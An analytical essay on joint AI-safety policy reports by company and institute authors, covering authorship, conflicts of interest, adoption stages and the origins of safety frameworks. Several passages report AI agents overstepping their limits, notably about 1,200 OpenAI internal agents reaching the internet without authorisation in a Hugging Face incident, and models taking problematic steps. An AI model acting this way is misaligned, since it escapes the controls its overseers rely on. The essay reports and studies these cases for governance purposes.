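# Joint reports by AI companies and research institutes on AI safety policy, and the influence they have

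## What joint reports are and how their influence can be judged

A joint report is a policy document whose authors include both staff of AI developers and people at universities, think tanks or non-profit institutes. Most concern the governance of advanced AI, such as what a company should test before it releases a system, what it should tell outsiders, and what governments should require of it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018), an early example, described how criminals, terrorists and hostile states might use AI, and advised researchers and governments on how to prepare. Three of its 26 authors were at OpenAI and twelve were at Oxford or Cambridge. In a recent example, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (28 September 2026), Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues asked governments to prepare for AI systems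 that speed up the building of their own successors. Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI in 2018 and has since co-founded Anthropic, signed both.

It is hard to establish whether joint reports change what companies do. Saying that a company "adopted" a recommendation can mean that an executive praised it in an interview or that outside inspectors watched the company carry it out. A company may also have followed a report's advice for reasons unrelated to the report.

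### The parties

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In earlier sources, "company" can refer to a non-profit. In 2018 the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, a press notice for that year's report, described OpenAI as "a leading non-profit AI research company".

Many frontier developers now have a *safety framework*, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. These frameworks set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. For example, a model that could guide an untrained person through making a pathogen might cross a threshold, and the company would then have to tighten security and use stricter filters.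 GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the frameworks slightly differently, as setting thresholds of unacceptable *risk* and policies for staying below them. The two descriptions are compatible because a model with dangerous abilities can still pose an acceptable risk if its safeguards hold.

Safety frameworks began as *self-commitments*, promises a company makes about its own conduct that no outside body can enforce. Parts of them are becoming law. GovAI's risk management team expected much of its work in 2026 to be about how companies can comply with new requirements from California, New York and the European Union.

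Many of the other authors come from university centres. The Oxford authors were mostly from the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, and the Cambridge authors from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). One Stanford researcher, Jacob Steinhardt, also signed the 2018 report. Among the think tanks, GovAI started about ten years ago, moved from Oxford to London in 2025 and had 40 full-time staff by the end of that year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington and concentrates on national security. RAND is a much older American research organisation that does a large part of its work for the US government.

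A *third-party evaluator* is an organisation outside the company that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. METR, in Berkeley, measures how long a task AI agents can finish on their own. Apollo Research, which began as a non-profit in London, looks for models that deceive the people running them. An *embedded evaluator* is a third-party evaluator whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the September 2026 paper, compares the idea to US nuclear plants, where the regulator's inspectors are permanently on site. Unlike the operator of a nuclear plant, whose inspectors have legal authority, a company that invited its evaluators in under a self-commitment can ask them to leave.

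Some industry bodies have a broader membership than others. Partnership on AI's partners include Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as well as the American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC and UNICEF. It gets 53% of its revenue from corporations and the rest from philanthropy. The Frontier Model Forum is closer to a trade body for AI developers. In *Our mission*, it calls itself an "industry-supported non-profit" and cites the technical expertise of its member firms.

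People move between all of these. Miles Brundage was at Oxford when he led the 2018 report and at OpenAI when he led its 2020 successor. Dawn Song, who signed the 2026 paper, is both a professor at Berkeley and Meta's vice president of AI research. So "company author" and "institute author" refer to the post someone held on the day of publication, and either label could have applied to a fair number of authors within a few years.

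### From 2018 to 2026

The 2018 report grew out of a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, published in April 2020, drew on a second workshop, held in April 2019, and made ten recommendations for making developers' claims checkable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That July four companies set up the Frontier Model Forum, and in September Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced a state AI Safety Institute. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. In 2025 a GovAI researcher served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's Code of Practice for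 general-purpose AI. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Cambridge paper, from the university's Programme on AI Science & Policy, came out on 28 September.

### Forms of collaboration

The simplest form of joint report is a co-authored paper, in which people from companies and research institutes put their names to one text. The September 2026 paper, which has 22 authors, is an example. Qubit notes that the authors stress that they are giving their own views and not their employers'. Signing in this way, in a *personal capacity*, does not bind the employer. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the paper, but OpenAI did not.

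Even a joint report's authors may not agree with all of it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), by Brundage, Avin and colleagues, had 58 authors, according to CSER's *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms*. The report states in a footnote that authorship does not imply agreement with all of its contents, except for the five main authors.

In a workshop consensus, experts meet and some of them write down what the group concluded. The 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues is partly a workshop consensus, since it combines the findings of the Oxford workshop with the authors' later research. GovAI's catalogue lists it as a "Joint Report", which is reasonable because the two forms often overlap. The word "consensus" is too strong, though, since a note in the margin warns that not all participants necessarily endorse all the findings. Other meetings leave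 even less evidence of their influence. In February 2025 GovAI hosted a closed reception in Paris on what third parties could do to improve safety frameworks. It was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets guests use what they heard but not reveal who said it, so nobody outside can trace an idea from that meeting to a company's policy.

A signed letter, by contrast, can be so short that everyone who signs it has presumably agreed to all of it. The one-sentence statement of May 2023, for example, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But it contains no measure a company could adopt, so no one can later check whether companies followed it.

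Some AI companies fund research by outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, runs an AI Safety Fund, which began with money from developers and philanthropists and announced a new round of grantees in December 2025. If only the grantees sign the resulting paper, it doesn't meet the definition of a joint report, although the funders may have had a say in which questions the grantees studied.

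Membership bodies also issue guidance. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief called "Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks" on 7 February 2025, one of many listed in its *Publications*. Partnership on AI has a framework for synthetic media, meaning images, sound and video that AI has generated or altered, and 18 organisations that support it have submitted case studies. When members help to write the guidance they will later apply, a high rate of adoption is to be expected and is therefore weak evidence of influence.

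### What each side gains

The institute gets information, access and an audience. Brundage and colleagues wrote in 2020 that people outside a developer are often badly placed to judge whether its conduct matches its stated principles, and that academics lack the computing resources to study large systems themselves. A co-author who works at the company can tell the institute which proposals are technically unworkable and, as far as their contract allows, may be able to explain how the company really does things. Company co-authors also give reporters a reason to cover the paper that a paper by academics alone would lack. Stan's news story on the September paper, *The window for action may close* (2026), names OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder in its second sentence.

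The company gets expertise from the institute. GovAI thinks writing a good safety framework is a considerable challenge that will probably require scientific study, and in 2025 a growing number of institutions, including AI companies, asked its researchers for advice. Companies also gain expertise through hiring. Graduates of GovAI's 2025 fellowships went on to work at Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum.

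The company also gains credibility that it has trouble building alone. According to the 2020 report, ethics principles without any means of checking them had led to accusations of "ethics washing", and large parts of the public did not trust the dominant AI organisations to regulate themselves. An outside name on the title page helps the company's credibility even if the outsider changed nothing in the text.

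Critics of joint reports worry about *regulatory capture*, in which rules or rule-makers come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. An institute might soften a paragraph because it fears losing its access, or a company might favour a costly rule because it can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. This possibility makes a report's influence harder to measure. If every developer adopts a recommendation within a month, the report may have changed the companies' behaviour, or the companies may have influenced what the report recommended.

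### The stages of adoption

A recommendation can reach five stages: endorsed, promised, written into company policy, practised, and verified by outsiders. An invented example shows how these stages differ. Suppose a joint report recommends that *developers give an outside evaluator twenty working days with every new model before release*, and there is a developer called Northgate.

1. **Endorsed.** Northgate's chief executive says in an interview that the twenty-day rule is a good idea. Nothing inside the company has changed. A Northgate scientist who signed the report in a personal capacity has not brought it even this far, because she was not speaking for Northgate.
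2. **Promised.** Northgate announces that it will follow the rule from its next model onward. Journalists and former employees now have a sentence to hold against it.
3. **Written into company policy.** The rule goes into Northgate's safety framework. Someone has to decide what counts as a "new model", who may grant exceptions and who answers for the result. A rule can shrink a good deal here. "Twenty working days" may come out as "adequate time".
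4. **Practised.** The evaluator gets its twenty days with the next model. It also gets them with the model after that, when a rival is about to launch and Northgate's sales team wants to go early.
5. **Verified by outsiders.** The evaluator, or an auditor who has seen the records, confirms publicly that the twenty days happened and that the model it tested is the one Northgate shipped.

The stages need not happen in this order. A company may do something for years without ever promising it, or delete a rule from its policy and keep following it out of habit. The last stage also doesn't make a self-commitment enforceable. If the auditor finds that Northgate gave its evaluator six days instead of the promised twenty, the public learns that Northgate broke its promise, but no one can force it to provide the other fourteen. Brundage and colleagues made much the same point in a footnote, where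 they wrote that verifying developers' claims would not be enough without bodies such as governments and standards organisations to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Some recommendations are too vague to place on the scale. One of the ten from 2020 asks developers to share more information about AI incidents, and a company could claim to have complied by publishing one extra paragraph. The same report offers a better standard in its definition of a *verifiable claim*, a falsifiable statement whose likely truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. "Twenty working days" meets that standard, but "more information" hardly does.

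### Why a company did what a report advised

Suppose Northgate gets all the way to the fifth stage. It is tempting to credit the report, and there are at least three explanations to choose from. Northgate may have acted because of the report. Or its own staff may have planned the twenty-day rule already and written it into the report as co-authors, in which case the report records a decision more than it causes one. Or an accident may have forced the company's hand, with the report lying unread in a drawer. (If a law required the rule, the company had little choice, and any influence the report had would have run through the legislature.)

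Evidence could, at least in principle, separate these explanations. If the report influenced developers' policies, those policies should contain some of its distinctive details. Twenty is an arbitrary number, so if several developers write "twenty working days" into their policies after the report is published, they probably got it from the same source. The evidence would be much stronger if one of those developers had no employee among the authors. Minutes showing that somebody first proposed the rule at a meeting where the report was discussed would be stronger still.

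If Northgate's staff had already planned the twenty days, there should be a budget line or draft policy that includes them from before the first workshop. Drafts of the report would show who added the sentence. One would also expect Northgate to adopt the items its own staff drafted and pass over the rest. Even if the plan came first, the report may have helped the staff win an argument against their own sales department, or brought the plan to competitors who would not have accepted it from Northgate. The report's influence therefore depends on whether the plan would have gone through without it, and an approved budget from before publication would be fairly strong evidence that it would have.

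If an incident prompted companies to adopt a report's recommendation, the evidence is mostly in when they adopted it and what they adopted. The recommendation goes unused for years, and then several companies adopt it within weeks of the same incident, including companies that never signed the report. Their measures also fit the incident more closely than they fit the report.

A company's policy change is likely to have more than one cause. An accident can lead the company to act, and it can then choose a remedy from a report because that remedy is the most readily available. The report then influences the choice of remedy but has little to do with the decision to act. To judge that influence, it is useful to know whether the company was discussing other remedies.

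The embedded evaluators of September 2026 show how hard it is to trace a report's influence. Chan and colleagues recommended that governments supervise frontier companies through embedded auditors. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to independent evaluators, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, a Romanian news report that relays The Guardian, so the paper's publication cannot have caused them to agree. Work on the paper might have helped, since Clark and Pachocki presumably read drafts. Earlier reports might also have helped. Third-party auditing was the first of the ten recommendations made in 2020, and in 2025 GovAI researchers worked out schemes for outsiders to check whether companies follow their safety frameworks.

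There were also many incidents. Stan reports that the paper itself cites the Hugging Face affair, in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents reached the internet without authorisation. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, most of which caused no known harm. Each of the three explanations has some support here, and the order of the dates rules out only the crudest version of the first.

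Two other problems make it hard to judge a report's influence by counting successes. First, the few frontier developers read the same reports, hire from the same small pool of people and hear about each other's accidents, so there is no unaffected company to compare them with. Second, reports may leave out advice that company co-authors would have refused to sign, so a report's recommendations may be widely adopted simply because its authors were cautious.

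The companies' internal drafts, budgets and minutes would settle most questions about the influence of joint reports. Outsiders can see only the dates, the wording, the author lists and some information about funding.

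## What the reports show about authors, money and advice

A joint report's title page lists the authors and their employers, and often includes a note on how far each author endorses the text. Readers can compare these details with the recommendations to roughly check the common suspicion that company co-authors soften the advice.

Four reports published between 2020 and 2026 suit this check because they overlap in subject and authors. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) made ten recommendations for checking developers' claims. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out ways for governments to regulate the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) called for outside auditors with access to companies' confidential information. The most recent is *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*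 (September 2026). The auditing report is not a joint report, because none of its authors listed a frontier developer as their employer. It is included as a comparison, to show what several of the same people advise without co-authors from a developer.

| Report | Led from | Authors at AI developers | Disclaimer | Main audience | Costliest advice for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2020 | OpenAI and Cambridge | 15 of 59 | Only the five main authors endorse everything | Developers | Share more information about incidents |
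| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | GovAI and OpenAI, with others | 8 of 24 | No author or employer necessarily endorses everything | Governments | Licences to release a model, and perhaps to develop one |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | AVERI | 0 of 48 | Only the corresponding author endorses everything; employers endorse nothing | Governments and developers | Open internal systems and records to auditors |
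| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy | At least 4 of more than 20 | Authors write in a personal capacity | Governments | A speed limit on the growth of capabilities |

The last column is a judgement about which recommendation would do most to delay a developer's products, expose its failures or give outsiders a say in its plans.

### Who signed

Of the 15 authors in 2020 who worked for AI developers, ten were at OpenAI and five at Google. That count excludes an author at the chipmaker Intel and Jasmine Wang, a main author who did part of the work while at OpenAI. The paper lists 59 authors, although CSER referred to 58 experts. In 2023, four authors were at OpenAI, two at Google DeepMind, and one each at Microsoft and Cohere For AI, the research arm of a smaller developer. A ninth, from Harvard, did the work while contracting for OpenAI. For September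 2026, Stan names Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Dawn Song, who holds posts at Berkeley and Meta.

Counting authors can understate a company's contribution. Anderljung and colleagues list what each of their six lead authors did, and credit only three with writing and research. Two of those three, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, worked at OpenAI, and the third, Markus Anderljung, was at GovAI. So OpenAI supplied a sixth of all the authors but probably did a much larger share of the drafting. The remaining authors could be included just for taking part in a workshop on a draft.

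Several people signed more than one of the reports, and some changed employer in between. O'Keefe signed from OpenAI in 2020 and 2023, and from the Institute for Law and AI in January 2026. Brundage also signed twice from OpenAI and then from AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing. Girish Sastry was at OpenAI in 2020 and independent by 2026. The auditing report therefore has at least three former developer staff among its authors, but no current ones. Leung moved in the opposite direction, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to OpenAI. All four reports recommend some form of outside scrutiny, but this may not be evidence of wide agreement, because a handful of people may have carried the idea from one report to the next.

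Some authors who don't work for developers also have something to gain. Five authors of the auditing report came from METR and Apollo Research, which test developers' models. Another came from UL Solutions, a product-testing company, and two more from the AI Underwriting Company. The report's recommendations include regular audits and explicit insurance cover for AI risks, which could bring organisations like these more work. Their conflict of interest is similar to a developer's but smaller, and they disclosed it in the same way, by naming their employers.

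Signing one of these reports commits an author to very little. Five people endorsed the whole 2020 report. The 2023 report carried a disclaimer that its authors, including the lead authors, did not necessarily endorse every claim, and only Brundage endorsed every claim in the January 2026 report. Of the 131 signatures on the three reports, six came with an endorsement of the full text. This is sensible for a long document with dozens of contributors, but it means that readers can't tell from the 2023 report whether its two Google DeepMind authors favoured licences.

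None of the three title pages names a funder. At the front of their report, Anderljung and colleagues thank 35 people for comments, including Clark, but name no funder there. A reader can see from a title page that an author works for OpenAI, but would have to look elsewhere to learn whether an institute had taken a grant from the company.

### What the advice asks of companies

Five of the ten recommendations in the 2020 report are for developers alone. Brundage and colleagues asked them to run red-teaming exercises, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and to try offering bounties to outsiders who discover bias or safety flaws. They also asked for more information about incidents, shared tools for protecting privacy, and a detailed estimate of the computing power used in at least one project. The only recommendation for governments is to spend more on computing power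 for academics. For third-party auditing, the idea most likely to constrain a company, Brundage and colleagues proposed a task force to research the options.

CSER described all of this as voluntary. A developer could have done its share of the ten recommendations without delaying a product for long. Incident sharing would probably have hurt developers the most, because competitors and journalists could use a company's published failures against it.

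Three years later Anderljung and colleagues argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They focused on frontier models because dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models can spread quickly to people who remove the safeguards. They wanted governments to set up a process for writing safety standards, to make developers register and report what they are building, and to have some means of enforcement, such as licences or a supervisory authority that can punish violations.

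A licence could let a regulator stop a company from releasing its product, which nothing in the 2020 report came close to. But the authors offered licences as an option to consider, and they warned against both overregulating and moving too slowly. They also listed standards that companies could start on without a law, including risk assessments before release and scrutiny by outside experts. If an assessment came out badly enough, the company would not release the model. They thought stricter practices might be needed later, including avoiding large jumps in capability from one generation of models to the next.

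Company authors who support such rules seem to be advising against their employers' interests, because the rules would apply to models at or near the state of the art and so would first burden companies like OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such advice is usually more credible than advice that suits the person giving it. But a licence may be costly enough to keep smaller rivals out, which would help those same employers. Which reading is right would depend on the details of the scheme, such as whether a licence costs more for larger companies. Anderljung and colleagues did not specify those details, and they acknowledged that even their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation.

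The auditing report defines four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues described the lowest level as the peak of current practice and recommended it as a baseline for every developer of frontier systems, which they defined as systems no more than a year behind the best. They set the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements, and examine the whole organisation, including AI systems it uses only internally. They thought the top two levels were not yet feasible.

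The auditing report is not clearly the toughest of the four, as it should be if company co-authors reliably soften advice. Opening a company's records to auditors is a serious demand, but it is less drastic than limiting how fast the company's models may improve, which a paper signed by OpenAI's chief scientist proposed. This is only weak evidence that company co-authors don't reliably soften advice, because the reports deal with different problems and share some authors, and because incidents in the second half of 2026 may have changed what people were willing to sign.

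The change of audience may explain more than the author lists do. A recommendation to a government requires nothing of a company until the government acts on it, and no one can accuse the company of failing to adopt it before then. Company staff may also sincerely prefer a law to a promise, since a law binds their rivals too. Brundage and colleagues touched on this in 2020 when they asked how a developer could verify that its competitors were not cutting corners.

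### The three priorities of September 2026

Chan and colleagues wrote for policymakers, up to heads of government. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a feedback loop in which AI systems take over the work of AI researchers, build better successors, and compress years of progress into months or less. Only thousands of people do this research today, but a company could run copies of a capable system in parallel, which might add the equivalent of millions of researchers.

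Some of their evidence comes from the companies where some of them work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed tasks that would take staff days. Olson adds that the authors consider an explosion far from certain, because limits on computing power, slow training runs, diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate could each prevent it.

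Their first priority is for governments to find out how far the automation has gone, for instance by placing auditors inside frontier companies and making the companies report a set of indicators. These would include the extent of automation, the pace of progress, how the company divides its research spending, and whether AI systems take part in high-stakes research decisions. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of this voluntarily. A legal duty would make them publish it even when the figures look bad, and would also cover companies that have published nothing.

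The second priority is to develop ways of steering and constraining an intelligence explosion, and it includes most of the expensive advice. Besides the speed limit, the authors suggest safety requirements that a company must meet to continue development, and the ability to shut down high-stakes experiments. Companies would do such research in secure, isolated environments such as air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. Governments could share information with each other about incidents and clarify how deterrence would work during an explosion, so that nobody escalates by mistake. They could also agree to pace progress if necessary, and develop the tools for verifying such an agreement before they need it.

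The third priority is preparing society, and governments would do most of that work. The authors want AI systems to follow the law, and they want citizens, civil society and the branches of government to be able to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI. They also ask for emergency plans for major cyberattacks, biological incidents, mass disruption of jobs, geopolitical instability and loss of control over AI systems.

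Chan and colleagues present the measures under each priority as examples, introducing them with "such as". A signatory could therefore agree that governments need some way to constrain an intelligence explosion but oppose a speed limit. A company that later resists one of the measures would not be contradicting the three priorities, let alone its own policy.

### What "personal capacity" leaves unclaimed

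TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów*, a Polish news report, gives the authors' job titles and their personal-capacity disclaimer in the same sentence. The signatures are news because of the job titles, even though the disclaimer means the authors are not speaking for their employers.

Pachocki's signature is no evidence that OpenAI supports a speed limit or would accept one if its competitors did. It also doesn't show whether anyone at OpenAI reviewed the text before publication, or whether the company objected to any of it.

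A signature in a personal capacity still has some value, because colleagues and anyone who later questions OpenAI in public can see what its chief scientist was prepared to put his name to. He may also find it harder to argue the opposite inside the company. The disclaimers in the three earlier reports allow an author to disagree with parts of the text, whereas a personal-capacity note means only that the author is not speaking for the employer.

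Such a note also doesn't change the author's interests. An employee who speaks only for himself still draws a salary, and may own shares whose value depends on the rules he recommends. Readers need to know what an author stands to gain as well as whom the author speaks for, and they may mistake a note about whom the author speaks for as disclosure of both.

In a 2024 article on AI policy, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that highly committal policies should have to meet a high standard of evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that five of the seventeen had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024 a note was added to the article: "Several authors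 have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." It also stated that the article reflected the authors' personal views. Casper and colleagues did not accept the note as a remedy, and they were right, because readers still couldn't tell which authors had a stake in which companies.

The figure of five in seventeen comes from a single article that Casper and colleagues were arguing against, so it is not an estimate of how often policy authors leave out their ties. It also does not show that the ties shaped the article's argument, which twelve other people signed. The joint reports of 2020 and 2023 are better at disclosing ties. Both list Gillian Hadfield, for example, as a University of Toronto professor and as affiliated with OpenAI.

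### How much industry money reaches academics

The best-known count of such ties covers careers only up to about 2020, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) checked the websites and CVs of 267 research faculty in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They recorded whether each person had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A wider measure also counted anyone whose doctoral or postdoctoral work such a company had funded, or who had ever worked for one, even as an intern. They treated faculty who had published at least one paper on AI ethics or its effects on society since 2015 as a separate group.

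| Group | Direct funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All 267 faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| 135 working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| 49 with a paper on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The commonly quoted figure of 97% leaves out 16 of the 49 ethics authors, because Abdalla and Abdalla found too little information about them. The true figure could be anywhere from 65%, if none of the 16 had a tie, to 98%, if all of them did. The same calculation for direct funding of the whole faculty gives a range of 29% to 73%. The wider measure is probably also biased upwards, because one known internship is enough for a "yes", while a "no" presumably requires information about a whole career.

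The table also gives little support to the idea that companies sought out the ethicists, because among those with known funding, ethics authors had received company money at the same rate as AI researchers in general. Abdalla and Abdalla included the AI group because interest in AI of any kind might explain the pattern. They go further than their data when they write that a majority of ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", since they measured only whether someone had ever received any.

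A tie to a company does not predict what a person will say, either. Geoffrey Hinton has one by the widest measure, because he used to work at Google. Since leaving, he has been one of the most outspoken people warning about AI, and he signed the September 2026 paper. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people who repeatedly depend on a company's money, or spend years in its offices, tend to absorb its view of which questions are sensible. They think most academics are well-intentioned, and they do not claim that companies set out to manipulate them.

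That argument could apply to policy writing too. Abdalla and Abdalla searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary on the social impact of AI and found 17 pieces by academics or company researchers. In ten of them, at least one author had a financial tie at some point. But their samples are small, the four universities they studied are among the richest in the field, and they did not study think tanks. Testing whether money changes what researchers conclude would also require experiments and comparisons of funded with unfunded work.

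Philanthropic money needs the same scrutiny as company money when the donor has ties to a developer. Abdalla and Abdalla cite reporting by *The Intercept* that Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, took advice on which academic AI ethicists his private foundation should fund. Their table counts only money from companies, so it would leave out a grant from such a foundation, though the distinction may matter little to an institute that depends on the grant. With either kind of money, it would help to know whether the donor owns shares in a developer, who chose the research question, and whether the donor could end the grant after an unwelcome report. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has received both kinds, and these questions apply to both.

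The standard also applies to critics' funding. Google once dismissed research by the Campaign for Accountability, a group that had criticised it, because Oracle had paid for the work. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google thereby accepted their premise that a funder's interests are a reason to doubt the research.

### The critics' case and the institutes' answer

The critics' most practical complaint is that outside names make a company look respectable without changing anything. Abdalla and Abdalla quote members of Partnership on AI who concluded that its non-profit partners had no power there and served "a legitimating function". Access Now, a human rights organisation, left the partnership after finding that it had not changed the attitude of member companies. A joint report could similarly give a company a reputation for taking advice, even though the report's advice is directed at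 someone else.

Casper and colleagues worry more about delay. They describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research whenever regulation came near, and they warn that demands for "evidence-based" AI policy could delay regulation in the same way. Their objection fits the 2020 report better than the later ones, since task forces and pilot projects are an easy way to postpone a decision. It doesn't fit the September 2026 paper, which calls for governments to act before the evidence is complete.

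Disclosure, the milder remedy, informs readers of a conflict of interest and leaves them to allow for it. Abdalla and Abdalla prefer sequestration, a term from medical ethics for ending or severely cutting back financial relationships between researchers and the industry. Strict sequestration would end joint reports. The auditing report comes closest to what would replace them, but it would hardly meet a strict standard either, because three of its authors are former OpenAI staff.

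The institutes respond that outsiders cannot do useful work without access. Brundage and colleagues argued in January 2026 that public information rarely shows under what conditions a company ran its tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results. Anyone who wants to know has to deal with the company. To limit conflicts of interest, they proposed that auditors should have to disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and industry. They also wanted research into ways of paying auditors that don't leave them dependent on the company they audit. They wrote these proposals for auditors, but most would easily extend to people who write policy reports.

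Abdalla and Abdalla accept much of this. They call it nearly impossible to do critical work on systems that companies protect as trade secrets, and they conclude that academics who want to do good have to expose themselves to conflicts of interest. But they disagree with the institutes about how researchers should get access. They want legislation that forces companies to give access to unaffiliated researchers, so that nobody has to stay on good terms with a company to study it.

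The two camps have moved closer together on that point. Casper and colleagues want regulation that aims first to bring evidence about risks into the open, and the embedded auditors with mandatory reporting that Chan and colleagues propose would do that. Casper also signed the auditing report, as did Bommasani, whose article he had criticised. Critics may still object to company staff helping to draft such rules, because an indicator that is easy for Anthropic to report may not be the one that matters most. An institute could partly answer that objection by publishing who proposed each indicator.

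A joint report doesn't show who influenced whom. Leung and O'Keefe of OpenAI and Anderljung of GovAI did much of the writing on a 2023 report that favoured government intervention and took licences seriously. Anderljung may have persuaded the other two, they may have brought the idea from OpenAI, or all three may already have believed it for years. The author list, disclaimer, text and any funding statement would be the same in each case.

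## Case history: safety frameworks

Safety frameworks are better documented than most recommendations, and most of the documents are public and dated. Between May 2023 and the end of 2025, the idea spread from a co-authored paper to company policies, an international pledge, and rules in California, New York and the European Union. In February 2026, however, Anthropic withdrew the promise that had made its framework famous.

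### From a paper to a company policy

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) argued that developers should test their models for the ability to cause extreme harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Thirteen of the 21 authors worked at developers: ten at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI, and Jack Clark at Anthropic. The others included two GovAI researchers and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, later became METR.

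Some of the proposed tests measure what a model can do, such as exploiting software flaws, manipulating people or helping to build a weapon. Others measure whether the model tends to use such abilities harmfully. Shevlane and colleagues advised developers to delay a training run, or pause one already under way, if the results were worrying enough. They also advised companies not to promise customers or investors a specific model by a specific date, since that would make a delay harder. They asked developers to write internal policies for running the tests, reporting the results and responding to them, but did not set out what those policies should contain.

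ARC Evals (now METR) supplied much of the content that September. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed that a developer state which dangerous capabilities its current protections could handle, and stop making its models more capable if they exceeded those limits. A good policy would name the limits, the protections, the tests that give early warning, and the response if protections fall behind, including a pause. It would also give outsiders some way to check whether the company was following it.

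ARC Evals hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because development would stop only if tests found danger. It expected voluntary policies to be inadequate on their own. A month later, it edited the paragraph on this point after readers worried that it would seem to offer companies a substitute for regulation.

Anthropic had published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September, a week before ARC Evals published its proposal, but ARC Evals' advice had evidently reached Anthropic before either published. Anthropic's announcement thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that "inspired our approach" and for expertise on testing autonomous capabilities. METR also mentions that it had been consulting with several parties.

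It's also hard to call ARC a complete outsider. Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the proposal's intellectual content, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

### How a framework works

A typical framework has four parts: a threshold, a test, a required safeguard and a decision. Biological weapons are a good example because most frameworks cover them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) puts clauses from twelve companies' policies side by side. These policies include version 2.2 of Anthropic's, which applied from May 2025 until the company rewrote its policy in February 2026.

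Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon and use it. The company committed to testing a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, because a skilled user might get around the refusals and someone who stole the model could remove them. Testers also had to consider the tools a realistic attacker would have, since testing with poor tools could make a dangerous model look harmless.

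A model that reached the threshold needed the safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a name based on laboratory biosafety levels. One set covers use of the model and includes monitoring and red-teaming evidence that misuse would be very difficult. The other protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

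If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that wasn't possible, the company promised to withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, to delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the ASL-3 security standard was in place.

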